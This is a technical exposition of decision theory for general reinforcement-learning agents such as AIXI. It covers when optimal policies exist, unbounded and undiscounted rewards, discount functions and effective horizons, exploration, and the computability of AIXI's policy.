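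A smaller class of policies is enough for some purposes. *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming*, by Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin, proves that for finitely many moves there are ε-optimal strategies measurable with respect to the analytic sets (the projections of Borel sets like E) and the sets built from them. Bertsekas and Shreve prefer the universally measurable class because composing two universally measurable functions gives another. This can fail for the smaller class, which causes trouble when a policy acts over several steps.

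Bertsekas and Shreve report that, for a fixed initial state and a finite horizon, the optimal value is the same for Borel policies as for universally measurable ones. The choice between them matters only when a single policy has to do well from every initial state at once. Bertsekas and Shreve also point out that if the random outcomes take only countably many values, the integrals become sums and no measurability restrictions are needed. History-based agents with finitely many actions and observations meet this condition, so Lattimore and Hutter can ignore measurability.

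### Goals other than summed rewards

The compactness proof does not require the agent's goal to be a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum with a utility u, which assigns a number to each complete history, and show that an optimal policy exists if u is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines the value of u. They also allow interactions that may end after finitely many steps. In that case, u must also assign utilities to finite histories and be continuous over finite and infinite histories together.

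A discounted sum with summable weights is continuous, because the first n rewards determine it to within Γ_{n+1}. The utility u could also be the square root of that sum. A diner with this utility prefers a certain total of 0.5, which has a utility of about 0.71, to an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an expected utility of 0.5. A diner who maximises the expected sum is indifferent between them. Wyeth and Hutter note that a deterministic policy is still enough, for the same reason as with rewards.

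The extension to interactions that never end stays close to the original theorem. Suppose u is continuous and lies between 0 and 1, and for any finite history h, let m(h) be the greatest lower bound on the utilities of its possible continuations. As the history gets longer, fewer continuations remain, so m(h) can't fall, and because u is continuous, m(h) converges to u. If the agent's reward at each step is the increase in m, its total undiscounted reward is u minus a constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

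These rewards also satisfy Assumption 9. With finitely many actions, observations and rewards, the space of infinite histories is compact, so a continuous utility u is uniformly continuous. For every ε, there is then a length n such that the first n steps determine u to within ε in every history, and no policy can collect more than ε after step n. A continuous utility therefore amounts to an undiscounted sum of history-dependent rewards whose tails converge to zero uniformly.

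An optimal policy can exist even when utility is not continuous. Suppose the diner's only goal is to eat pizza infinitely often. Her utility is discontinuous because no finite history determines whether she succeeds, yet she can achieve the goal by always eating pizza. However, Wyeth and Hutter warn that optimal policies are commonly undefined for goals that depend only on the distant future.

Upper semicontinuity is enough here too. For example, suppose a diner's goal is never to eat Chinese food. A diner who eats pizza for n evenings and then Chinese food fails for every n, but in the limit the diner always eats pizza and succeeds. The utility jumps up at the limit, which doesn't prevent a best policy from existing, whereas in the undiscounted delay problem it jumps down.

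## Unbounded rewards and undiscounted sums

The existence theorem in the previous section assumed rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards that grow over time can still have a finite discounted sum if the weights shrink fast enough. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, no reward at step t exceeds B_t in absolute value, and that Σ γ_t B_t is finite. Then in every history

Σ |γ_t r_t| ≤ Σ γ_t B_t < ∞,

so every policy has a well-defined value.

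Suppose γ_t = 0.9^t and rewards grow by a factor of 1.05 per step, so B_t = 1.05^t. The terms of the bound are then 0.945^t, which add up to about 17.2. If rewards grow by a factor of 1.2 instead, the terms are 1.08^t and their sum diverges. If the environment gives a reward of 1.2^t at every step, every policy has infinite value. The sum is finite only when the growth factor is below 1/0.9, or about 11% growth per step.

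If there are finitely many actions and observations, an optimal policy still exists despite the growing rewards. Dividing each reward by B_t and multiplying its weight by B_t leaves the product γ_t r_t unchanged. The new rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the new weights are summable, so this is the bounded-reward problem with a different discount.

The bound B_t has to cover the largest possible reward, which is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose each step multiplies the reward by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The largest possible reward grows too fast for γ = 0.9, but the expected reward grows by a factor of only (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per step, so the expected discounted sum is finite. *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (1975) uses conditions of this type, bounding the reward at each step and a weighted moment of the next state. It proves that some *stationary* policy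 is optimal, meaning one whose action depends only on the current state. *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform* (2020) transforms the Bellman operator so that it becomes a contraction even with unbounded rewards.

### No computable discount works everywhere

In these examples, we could check the discount against the growth of rewards in one known environment. A general agent doesn't know its environment, and no positive computable discount shrinks fast enough to keep the weighted sum of rewards finite in every computable environment (one that a computer program can simulate). If one program can compute γ_t, another can compute 1/γ_t, so there is a computable environment that gives reward 1/γ_t at step t whatever the agent does. Each weighted reward is then 1, and their sum is infinite.

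A single uncomputable discount can make the weighted sum finite for every computable bound B_t. There are countably many such bounds, so we can put them in a list. Let γ_t be 2^(−t) divided by the largest value that the first t bounds on the list take at step t (or by 1, if that is larger). From step i on, the i-th bound multiplied by γ_t is at most 2^(−t), so its weighted sum is finite.

Even this discount doesn't help an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. Suppose environment number i pays 4^i at the first step and nothing afterwards, and the agent gives it probability 2^(−i). The value in each environment is finite, but the expected first payment is the sum of 2^i over all i, which is infinite. Discounting can't fix this because the whole payment comes at the first step. The agent would need probabilities that fall faster than the payments rise, which a universal prior rules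 out.

### Unbounded utility under a universal prior

A universal prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, usually a higher one if its description is shorter. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, studied an agent with such a prior that makes a single choice. The environment is an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. The theorem has three hypotheses:

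- The agent considers every computable function that agrees with its tests so far and gives an output for every input.
- Each of these functions has positive probability, and some computable function of the program's number gives a positive lower bound on it. The probabilities themselves needn't be computable.
- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function of the output.

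Under these hypotheses, the series for the expected utility of trying k doesn't converge. A bounded utility function always has convergent expectations, so a computable utility function has convergent expectations exactly when it is bounded.

The theorem holds because enormous numbers can have very short descriptions. Written as text, 10^100 takes six characters, or 48 bits. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, then including this number divides the probability by 2^48, or about 3 × 10^14, while the reward can grow by a factor of 10^100. Adding three more characters gives 10^10^100 and divides the probability by a further factor of about 17 million.

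To prove the theorem, de Blanc numbers all programs and lets B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for input k, ignoring those that never finish. This sequence is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, and for any computable function f, B(j) is larger than f(j) for infinitely many j.

For each program n that gives an output for k, he constructs a hypothesis that reproduces the test results and maps k to a number whose utility is, in absolute value, at least program n's output. Since the construction is mechanical, the lower bound on each hypothesis's probability is computable too. Let q(j) be the largest reciprocal of the lower bounds for the first j hypotheses. Because q is computable, B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, the program with the largest output gives a hypothesis whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value and whose probability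 is at least 1/q(j), so its term in the series is at least 1 in absolute value. A series with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to an agent that interacts with its environment forever. The prior again covers all computable environments, here deterministic ones, with a computable positive lower bound on each environment's probability. Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of the agent's perceptions, and it must be *computably unbounded from above*. This means that a program can compute lower bounds on utility from finite beginnings of the sequence. These bounds must hold for every continuation and get arbitrarily large among the sequences that agree with what the agent has seen so far. A discounted sum of non-negative rewards meets this condition if the weights are positive and computable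 and individual rewards have no upper limit. Each partial sum is then a lower bound on utility, since later rewards can't reduce it.

Under these hypotheses, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is instead computably unbounded from below, expected utility is −∞ or undefined, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined. The paper's abstract states only that expected utility is undefined, which is slightly stronger than what the theorem establishes when utility is unbounded only from above. The difference hardly matters for choosing a policy, because policies that all have value +∞ can't be usefully ranked either.

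### Ways out and their costs

De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest remedy, but it makes the agent almost indifferent to large differences between outcomes whose utilities are near the bound. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000). Saving one million lives then has utility 0.9990, and saving two million has utility 0.9995. The agent prefers saving one million for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving two million, because 0.999 × 0.9995 is only about 0.9985. Replacing 1,000 with a larger constant only moves the problem to larger numbers.

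We could instead change the prior, and de Blanc also raises the possibility that an agent shouldn't consider all computable environments. This avoids the theorem only if the prior gives some computable environments probability zero or makes their probabilities shrink too fast to have any computable lower bound. An agent that gives its true environment probability zero can never learn that it is in that environment. And if we exclude environments because their rewards are too large, the agent's beliefs depend on its preferences.

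De Blanc also suggests an uncomputable utility, the Kolmogorov complexity of the perception sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. He states that this utility is unbounded but has a finite expectation under any policy. For computable policies, this is true under his example prior, which gives program number i a weight of 2^(−i). Writing down i takes only about log₂ i bits, so complexity rises much more slowly than the weights fall. However, the claim fails for the more common weights 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the environment. The environments that show n ones followed by zeros forever provide a counterexample. Up to a constant factor, the weights 2^(−K) give them at least as much probability as any computable distribution over n. One such distribution is proportional to 1/(n (log n)²), and the expected complexity of n under it is already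 infinite.

De Blanc adds that his result doesn't cover utilities that depend on something other than perceptions, such as the actual welfare of one's family. Whether these have finite expectations depends on the utility function, and he thinks the argument may extend to some of them.

The last option is to compare policies without taking expectations. An agent could prefer one policy to another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But if two policies choose different next actions, a and b, some computable environments give huge rewards only after a and others only after b, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment. Summing the differences between the policies across environments fails for the same reason, since the sum contains infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1. Comparing median utilities avoids these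 problems, but an agent that maximises the median would accept a 49% chance of disaster to improve it slightly.

### Undiscounted sums with a ceiling

Without a discount, the sum of rewards can be infinite even if each reward is bounded, as when an agent earns 1 at every step. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, bound the total instead. They wanted to score agents by how well they do across computable environments, and a discount would have added a free parameter to the score. Which of two agents is better can depend on how we weight early and late rewards. In their example, one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another averages 0.2 per cycle while exploring for 80 cycles, then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900.

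Legg and Hutter note that a discount both keeps the sum finite and expresses a preference about timing. They drop the discount and have the environment's rewards do both, requiring that rewards are non-negative and never total more than 1. A policy's value is then its expected total reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount weights add up to 1, multiplying each reward by its weight gives an environment that meets this requirement. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the diner's first pizza would give a reward of 0.5 and the Chinese dinner after it 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their approach places an extra condition on environments. For example, it excludes an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step.

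Legg and Hutter's ceiling on total reward guarantees that every policy has a value, but not that an optimal policy exists. The delay problem meets their condition because it gives a single reward that is always less than 1, yet it has no optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter note that the undiscounted approach can work if every environment satisfies their Assumption 9, which the delay problem violates.

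Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't need a best policy in each environment. It adds up an agent's values across environments, with weight 2^(−K) for an environment of complexity K, and this sum is finite for any agent. It is a separate question whether some agent attains the highest possible score, and the delay problem doesn't settle it. A mixture of environments can have a best policy even if one of them has none. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to the delay problem and 1/2 to an environment in which stopping after n waits pays 1/(n+1). Stopping after n waits then has the expected payment

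½ · (n+1)/(n+2) + ½ · 1/(n+1).

This is 0.75 if the agent stops immediately and 0.583 if it waits once, and it keeps falling towards 0.5 with each further wait, so the agent should stop immediately.

If rewards can be negative, an undiscounted value may not exist even when the running total stays bounded. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment that pays (−1)^t at step t, so that the running total alternates between −1 and 0. The paper therefore considers only environments in which every agent's value exists and lies between −1 and 1. Hordijk, in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, instead requires the total absolute reward to be finite for each policy. The delay problem satisfies both conditions but has no optimal policy, so neither condition guarantees one.

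### Why penalties are easier than rewards

If all rewards have the same sign, the running total moves in only one direction, so it can't oscillate. But which sign they have matters for whether a best policy exists.

Suppose rewards are undiscounted and never positive, and there are finitely many actions and observations. Let V_n(π) be the expected total reward over the first n steps under policy π. Later rewards cannot raise this total, so the value V(π) is the greatest lower bound of V_n(π) over all n.

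If V(π) is below some number c, then V_n(π) is already below c for some n. Every policy that acts like π for the first n steps has the same V_n, and its later rewards can only make its value lower. So if a sequence of policies converges to π, their values must eventually be below c as well. This means that the value can jump up at a limit but never down, which is upper semicontinuity. The space of policies is compact, so an optimal policy exists. The penalties can be arbitrarily large, and they needn't shrink over time. (If the expected total is −∞ under every policy, all policies are equally bad and each of them counts as optimal.)

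With non-negative rewards, the inequalities reverse. V(π) is the least upper bound of the V_n(π), so the value can jump down at a limit but never up. This guarantees that a worst policy exists, but not a best one. In the delay problem, the worst policy is to never stop.

Subtracting 1 from every total in the delay problem gives totals that penalties alone can't produce. Stopping after n waits would give −1/(n+2), and never stopping would give −1. If the penalties for waiting forever add up to 1, they exceed 0.9 after enough waits. An agent that stops then has a total below −0.9, whereas −1/(n+2) is close to zero. Giving a reward of −1 at the start and then running the original problem does produce these totals, but this mixes penalties with positive rewards, and there is still no best policy. The theorem depends on the sign of each reward, so negative totals aren't enough.

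### Positive and negative dynamic programming

In the theory of Markov decision processes, these two cases go back to Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966) and David Blackwell's *Positive dynamic programming* (1967). The names refer to the sign of the rewards. A positive cost is a negative reward, so the "positive costs problems" that Yu discusses in *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2014) belong to the negative case.

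Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, describes an example of Blackwell's in which every single reward is at most one dollar but the total has no upper limit. At level n, the agent can cash in 2^n − 1 dollars, which it receives one dollar per step. Or it can gamble, which takes it to level n+1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the game with nothing. If it gambles k times and then cashes in, its expected total is

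(2^(n+k) − 1)/2^k = 2^n − 2^(−k).

From level 1, this gives 1 dollar for cashing in at once, 1.50 after one gamble and 1.75 after two. The supremum is 2 dollars, and no policy attains it. An agent that gambles at every level is certain to lose eventually and gets nothing.

A policy that picks a fixed action for each level can't come close to the supremum at every level. At any level where it cashes in, it gets exactly one dollar less than the supremum, and if it never cashes in, it gets nothing. But the loss can be a tiny proportion of the supremum. An agent that gambles below level 10 and cashes in at level 10 or above gets at least 99.9% of the supremum from every starting level. More generally, Don Ornstein proved in 1969, in a theorem which Peerzada also describes, that if there are countably many states and the supremum is finite in each, then for every ε > 0 some stationary policy achieves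 at least a fraction 1 − ε of it from every state. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, proved a version for general state spaces, where the policy achieves the chosen fraction from a set of starting states that has probability one.

Randomizing can shrink the one-dollar gap. If the agent cashes in with probability 1/100 at every level, its expected total from level n is 2^n − 2/101, which is within two cents of the supremum. A smaller positive probability does even better, as in the delay problem.

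With non-negative rewards, an optimal policy may not exist, but Blackwell showed that, with countably many actions, the optimal value is the smallest non-negative solution of Bellman's equation. He also showed that repeatedly applying the Bellman operator, starting from 0, converges to this value. The equation for the delay problem has many solutions, and the smallest non-negative one is 1, the true supremum. However, a policy that always chooses an action attaining the maximum in the equation may wait forever.

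Schäl (1975), in *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, shows that under a condition close to the one in his 1972 theorem, a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses an action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation for the true optimal value. The condition limits what any policy can still expect to gain late on. Problems with only penalties satisfy it automatically, because there is nothing to gain.

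Schäl's paper relates this to a distinction from Dubins and Savage's work on gambling. A policy is *thrifty* if it always chooses actions that attain the maximum, and *equalizing* if it eventually leads to states where there is little left to gain. An optimal policy must be both. In the delay problem, never stopping is thrifty but not equalizing, because almost the full payment always remains available.

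The difficulty with penalties is calculating the optimal value. Schäl credits Strauch with showing that the best value under a time limit may not converge to the best value without one as the limit grows. In a simple example with infinitely many actions, the agent names a number n and receives a penalty of 1 after n steps. With any time limit, it can avoid the penalty by naming a number beyond the limit, so the best value is 0. Without a limit, the penalty arrives whatever number it names, so the best value is −1. Repeatedly applying the Bellman operator to an initial guess of 0 therefore never gets closer to the true value.

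This can't happen with finitely many actions and observations. If the agent can only postpone the penalty one step at a time, then postponing it forever is also a policy, and it incurs no penalty. Schäl's existence theorems extend this to compact infinite action sets, under continuity conditions. He notes that compactness can be too strict in practice, for instance when a firm can raise its stock to any level. It is then enough that the best actions for every finite horizon lie in a compact subset of the action set.

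## How the discount sets the planning horizon

When rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and observations, an optimal policy exists for every summable discount. Which policy is optimal depends on the discount, because its weights determine how long the agent will forgo reward for a later gain.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step. It can invest once, at any step. If it does, it earns nothing for the next L steps, then 2 per step forever after that.

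### Investing now, later or never

At step k, never investing is worth Γ_k before normalisation, since the agent earns 1 on all the remaining weight. Investing at once is worth 2Γ_{k+L}, because the doubled income starts at step k+L. So investing now beats never investing exactly when

Γ_{k+L} > ½ Γ_k.

In other words, more than half of the remaining weight must lie beyond the unrewarded steps. Hutter defines the *effective horizon* at step k as the smallest h for which Γ_{k+h} ≤ ½ Γ_k. Since Γ never rises, the agent prefers investing now to never investing exactly when L is below the effective horizon.

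With the geometric weights 0.95^t, the ratio Γ_{k+L}/Γ_k is 0.95^L for every k. This is 0.513 for L = 13 and 0.488 for L = 14, so the effective horizon is 14 and the agent accepts any L up to 13 at every age (the number of the current step). If the investment is worthwhile, the agent should make it at once, because waiting only postpones the gain.

With the quadratic weights 1/(t(t+1)), Γ_k is 1/k and the ratio is k/(k+L). The ratio exceeds one half exactly when L < k, so the effective horizon equals the agent's age k. An investment with L = 10 is therefore better than never investing only from age 11 onward.

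Age 11 is not the best time to start, though. Compare investing at age s with investing one step later. The delay gains a reward of 1 at step s and loses a reward of 2 at step s+L, so it pays as long as

1/(s(s+1)) > 2/((s+L)(s+L+1)).

For L = 10 and s = 23, the left side is 1/552 and the right side is 1/561, so the agent should wait. For s = 24, the two sides are 1/600 and 1/595, so it should invest, as it should at every later age. The best starting age is therefore 24. Measured from the first step, this plan has a value of 1 − 1/24 + 2/34, or about 1.017, compared with 1.004 for starting at age 11 and 1 for never investing.

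The agent holds to this plan from every earlier age, because its weights are attached to dates.

The effective horizon thus determines whether investing now is better than never investing, but not when to invest. For weights t^(−β) with β above 1, the best age to start investing is always greater than L, however long the horizon. With β = 1.1, an agent of age 10 has a horizon of roughly 10,000 steps. For an investment with L = 1,000, starting now is better for this agent than never starting, but its best plan is to wait until about age 1,140. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) added arbitrary discounts to AIXIjs, a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, and reports a related effect in simulation. The growing horizon of a power discount influenced when an agent collected distant rewards.

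The figure is one half because the investment doubles the agent's income. If it multiplied income by c, the agent would need more than 1/c of the weight to lie beyond the unpaid steps. Leike defines an ε-effective horizon, which contains all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight, so here ε = 1/c. Under γ = 0.95, the agent should accept at most 44 unpaid steps for a tenfold income forever, and at most 134 for a thousandfold income. Under the quadratic discount, it should accept any L below 999 times its age for a thousandfold income.

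### Five discounts and their horizons

Hutter compares five kinds of discount. The last two columns below give the values of his formulas for a lifetime m of 2,000, γ = 0.95 and β = 1.5.

| Discount | Weight γ_k | Remaining weight Γ_k | Effective horizon | At age 100 | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | 951 | 501 |
| Geometric | γ^k | γ^k/(1−γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | 14 |
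| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power | k^(−β), β > 1 | about k^(1−β)/(β−1) | about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1)k | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 10,000 | about 1 million |

The finite discount gives an agent a fixed lifetime. The agent's horizon is half its remaining time, so it becomes less willing to invest as it ages. Because all the discount's weights are equal, waiting gains the agent 1 and loses it 2, so it should invest either at once or not at all.

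For the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the formula gives 13.5, which rounds up to 14 whole steps. *Universal Intelligence* instead gives the horizon as 1/(1−γ), which is 20. This is how many steps the remaining weight would last if every step had the current weight. Hutter describes such an agent as planning no further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

The quadratic discount (β = 2) makes the horizon equal to the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing partly because people of age k seldom plan their lives more than about k years ahead. Other power discounts make the horizon a different multiple of age, such as 3 times for β = 1.5 and 1,023 times for β = 1.1.

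At β = 1 the weights would be 1/k, and their sum is infinite. The near-harmonic discount makes the sum finite by dividing these weights by ln² k, starting at k = 2 because ln 1 is zero. The total weight remaining after age k then falls roughly as 1/ln k. It halves each time the agent's age is squared, because squaring k doubles ln k. At age 100, the agent would give up several thousand steps of income rather than never invest.

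### How AIXI got its horizon

AIXI, Hutter's agent for unknown environments, originally had a lifetime of m steps. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI in 2000, calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. If m is known, the agent should maximise its total reward up to step m. But m is usually unknown, because how long people keep a system running depends on how well it performs.

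An agent that assumes the wrong lifetime can lose a lot of reward. An agent that expects to live for 2,000 steps will accept an investment with L = 999 at its first step. If its operators switch it off after step 1,000, it has earned 2 instead of 1,000. If it runs past step 2,000, all its weights are zero, so it has no reason to prefer any action.

The 2000 paper also considers letting the lifetime go to infinity, and gives an investment problem in which this fails. An agent that waits r steps without reward can then collect a reward of 1 on each of the next r² steps. With a lifetime of 110 steps, it should wait for 10 steps and collect for 100. With a lifetime of 10,100 steps, it should wait for 100 and collect for 10,000. As in the delay problem, the limit of these plans is to wait forever.

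A geometric discount makes sense if the agent has a constant chance of surviving each step, but according to the paper it replaces one arbitrary time-scale with another. Power weights don't require choosing a number of steps in advance. The paper grants that they might meet every practical need, but describes limiting the horizon from the start as uncomfortable. It leaves the matter open, suggesting that any sufficiently large and simply described lifetime, such as 2^(2^16) steps, might do. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, from later the same year, repeats this doubt. It also claims that most problems of balancing exploration against exploitation disappear with a large enough horizon or a general enough prior.

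*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) replaced the fixed lifetime m with general summable weights. Hutter wanted to prove that a single agent's future value approaches the best possible value as its age k goes to infinity. This result can't be stated with a fixed lifetime, because k can never exceed m.

Hutter's 2003 text proposes the universal discount 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k. Rewards at very large step numbers therefore keep substantial weight if those numbers have short descriptions. Hutter states that the resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. However, the weights are uncomputable and uneven. A reward at step 1,000,000 typically counts for more than one at an earlier step whose number has no short description.

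### Too short or too long

The main objection to a constant horizon is that some tasks need a longer one. As Hutter points out, a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Raising γ lengthens the horizon, but every γ below 1 still sets a limit. With γ = 0.999, for example, the agent accepts any L up to 692 but turns down 693. The agent also can't simply raise γ as it gets older, because it would then rank plans differently than it did at the start.

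The quadratic discount has no such limit. For any L, the agent eventually reaches an age, roughly 2.4 times L, at which it should invest. But its patience keeps growing. At age 1,000,000, the next 1,000 steps carry only about 0.1% of the remaining weight, and the agent would immediately begin an investment that yields no reward for 400,000 steps. One reason the 2000 paper gives for discounting is that good results shouldn't be delayed much for a marginal gain. An old agent with a growing horizon no longer meets this requirement over any period its users are likely to care about.

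The same agent is very impatient when young, because half of the total discount weight is on the first step. Its designers could make it patient from the start by beginning the step count at 1,000. They would then be choosing a time-scale again, though the effect of that choice would fade as the agent aged.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* raises a different concern about long horizons. It proves that AIXI's predictions become accurate over any bounded number of future steps, but notes that they may be unreliable when the horizon is not much shorter than the agent's age. The quadratic discount produces such a horizon. Kim and Lee later reduced this concern using a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which shows that such predictions converge for the whole future at once if the agent's mixture includes the true environment. But this covers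 only the future under the policy the agent follows, so it doesn't ensure accurate predictions about actions the agent never tries.

### Why exploration needs patience

Exploration gives up reward now for a chance of more later. Suppose the agent can spend one step without reward testing an unfamiliar method. It believes the method has a 5% chance of working. If the method works, the agent will receive a reward of 2 per step forever. Otherwise it goes back to receiving 1 per step. Testing now is worth 1.05 Γ_{k+1}, and never testing is worth Γ_k.

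With γ = 0.95, testing is worth 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 times as much as not testing, so the agent doesn't test. It learns nothing, so its belief stays at 5% and it makes the same calculation at every later step. If the method works, the agent misses 1 unit of reward per step forever. Never testing is the best policy given the agent's beliefs and discount, so better planning wouldn't help.

With the quadratic discount, testing beats never testing once k/(k+1) exceeds 1/1.05, which happens from age 21 on. The best age to test is 40 or 41. If the probability were lower, the agent would test later, but as long as the probability is positive, the agent would eventually test.

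The standard setting for this argument is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown odds. Hutter cites results showing that for any γ below 1, the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected value under the agent's beliefs, can get stuck on a worse arm. Lattimore and Hutter use regret, the total reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. For the Bayesian agent with geometric discounting, regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas other algorithms keep it logarithmic. Under certain conditions, a more farsighted discount makes the Bayesian agent's regret grow more slowly than the number of steps.

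Hutter proved a broader result in 2002 for ergodic MDPs, those where some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. If the agent's beliefs cover a countable class of such environments, including the true one, and γ_{k+1}/γ_k goes to 1, the Bayes-optimal policy's value converges to that of the best policy for the true environment. The weights 1/k² satisfy the condition on the ratio, but geometric weights don't, because their ratio stays at γ.

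The proof begins with a cruder policy. At age k, it acts at random for Δ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts optimally for those estimates. Δ has to grow with k so that the estimates improve, but the random steps' share of the remaining discount weight must shrink to zero. A growing horizon allows both. At age 1,000,000 under the quadratic discount, 1,000 random steps lose at most about 0.1% of the maximum possible value. Under γ = 0.95, 14 random steps can lose half of it.

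This shows that some policy does well in every environment in the class. Averaged over the agent's beliefs, the Bayes-optimal policy's value is at least as high as this crude policy's, so its average shortfall must also go to zero. With probability one, the agent's belief in the true environment doesn't shrink to zero, so the shortfall in that environment can't stay large either.

The restriction to ergodic environments matters because in other environments an agent may be unable to recover from a mistake, however patient it is. The 2000 paper gives two environments in which the first action leads either to a reward of 1 at every step or to no reward ever. The good and bad actions are swapped between the two environments, so no policy does well in both, whatever the discount.

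Not all work on universal agents uses growing horizons. Kim and Lee extend the results for their agent AIQI (2026) from geometric discounts to any discount that decays at least as fast as some geometric sequence. AIQI predicts its future returns directly instead of modelling the environment. The restriction on discounts keeps the effective horizon bounded, which AIQI needs because it predicts the discounted total of a fixed number of future rewards. It also excludes every discount that meets Hutter's 2002 condition, including the quadratic discount.

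AIQI keeps exploring even with a short horizon, because it picks a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. This lets it discover better options but doesn't lengthen the horizon. With γ = 0.95, the optimal policy is still not to make an investment with L = 14, even when the result of investing is known exactly.

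## What can be computed of AIXI's infinite-horizon policy

The compactness argument for bounded rewards shows that AIXI has an optimal policy when the discount is summable. The argument doesn't give an algorithm, because at each stage it selects a group that contains infinitely many policies from a sequence, and no finite calculation shows which groups are infinite. In some environments, no program can follow an optimal policy, even though the environment is easy to simulate.

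The following button problem is an example. The environment tosses a coin at each step until it lands heads, and the agent sees the results. The agent then presses a left or a right button, and the environment starts running computer program number n, one instruction per step, where n is the number of tails. At the step when the program halts, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it pressed left and the output is 0, or if it pressed right and the output is 1. All other rewards are zero.

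A best policy exists here, but no program can carry it out. For each n, the policy presses the button that will pay, or either button if neither will. Suppose a program could do this. We could then write another program that computes which button the policy presses for the new program's own number, and outputs 1 if the answer is left and 0 if it is right. (Programs can refer to their own numbers, by a standard theorem of computability theory.) For that number, the policy would press the button that pays nothing while the other button pays, which contradicts how the policy was defined.

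### Degrees of computability

A number is *computable* if a program can approximate it to within any given margin of error. The square root of 2 is computable, and so are the values in the diner's problem.

A number is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce rising approximations that converge to it, even if we never know how large the remaining error is. Examples are the values of Solomonoff's prior M, the model for AIXI's mixture of environments. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer, fed with random bits, produces output that starts with the string x. To approximate it, Leike runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−l) to a running total whenever a program of length l has output x. The total never falls, but we can't tell how close it is to M(x), because a program that hasn't produced x after a million steps may still do so later.

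A number is *limit computable* if a program can produce approximations that converge to it but may move up and down on the way. The probability M(xy)/M(x) that x continues with y is limit computable. As the program runs, better estimates of M(xy) raise the ratio and better estimates of M(x) lower it. We can stop such a program at any time and read off an answer, but we don't know how long it must run before the answer is close to correct.

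*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, a finer scale that classifies yes-or-no questions by the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" needed to state them.

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | A program always gives the right answer | Is n prime? |
| Σ1 | There is a k such that ... | Does program n ever halt? |
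| Π1 | For every k, ... | Does program n run forever? |
| Δ2 | A program's answer is right after finitely many changes | Does program n halt while program m runs forever? |
| Σ2 | There is an i such that for every k, ... | Does program n run forever on some input? |
| Π2 | For every i there is a k such that ... | Does program n halt on every input? |
| Δ3 | Has both a Σ3 and a Π3 form | Does program n halt on every input while program m does not? |
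| Σ3 | There is an i such that for every j there is a k ... | Does program n halt on every input from some point on? |
| Δ4 | Has both a Σ4 and a Π4 form | Does program n halt on every input from some point on, while program m does not? |

For the Δ2 example, a program can answer no until program n halts, then yes, and then no again if program m halts. Its answer changes at most twice, but there is no general way to tell whether another change is coming. Computable numbers and policies are at level Δ1, and limit-computable ones are at Δ2. Above Δ2, a program can't converge to the right answers without an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

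A problem is *Σ1-hard* if solving it would let us answer every Σ1 question, including whether any given program halts. Hardness at other levels is defined in the same way. Hardness results are lower bounds on difficulty, while a statement such as "the policy is Δ3" is an upper bound.

### Truncating the future

Suppose the agent knows its environment, and the environment is a computable *measure*, meaning that the probabilities of the possible continuations always sum to one. At step k, the agent can then plan over its ε-effective horizon alone, up to a step m with

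Γ_m / Γ_k ≤ ε.

Rewards from step m onward add at most ε to the value, so the agent only has to examine the finitely many histories that end before step m. It works backwards from the last of these steps, taking the maximum value over actions and the average over percepts, which gives the optimal value to within ε.

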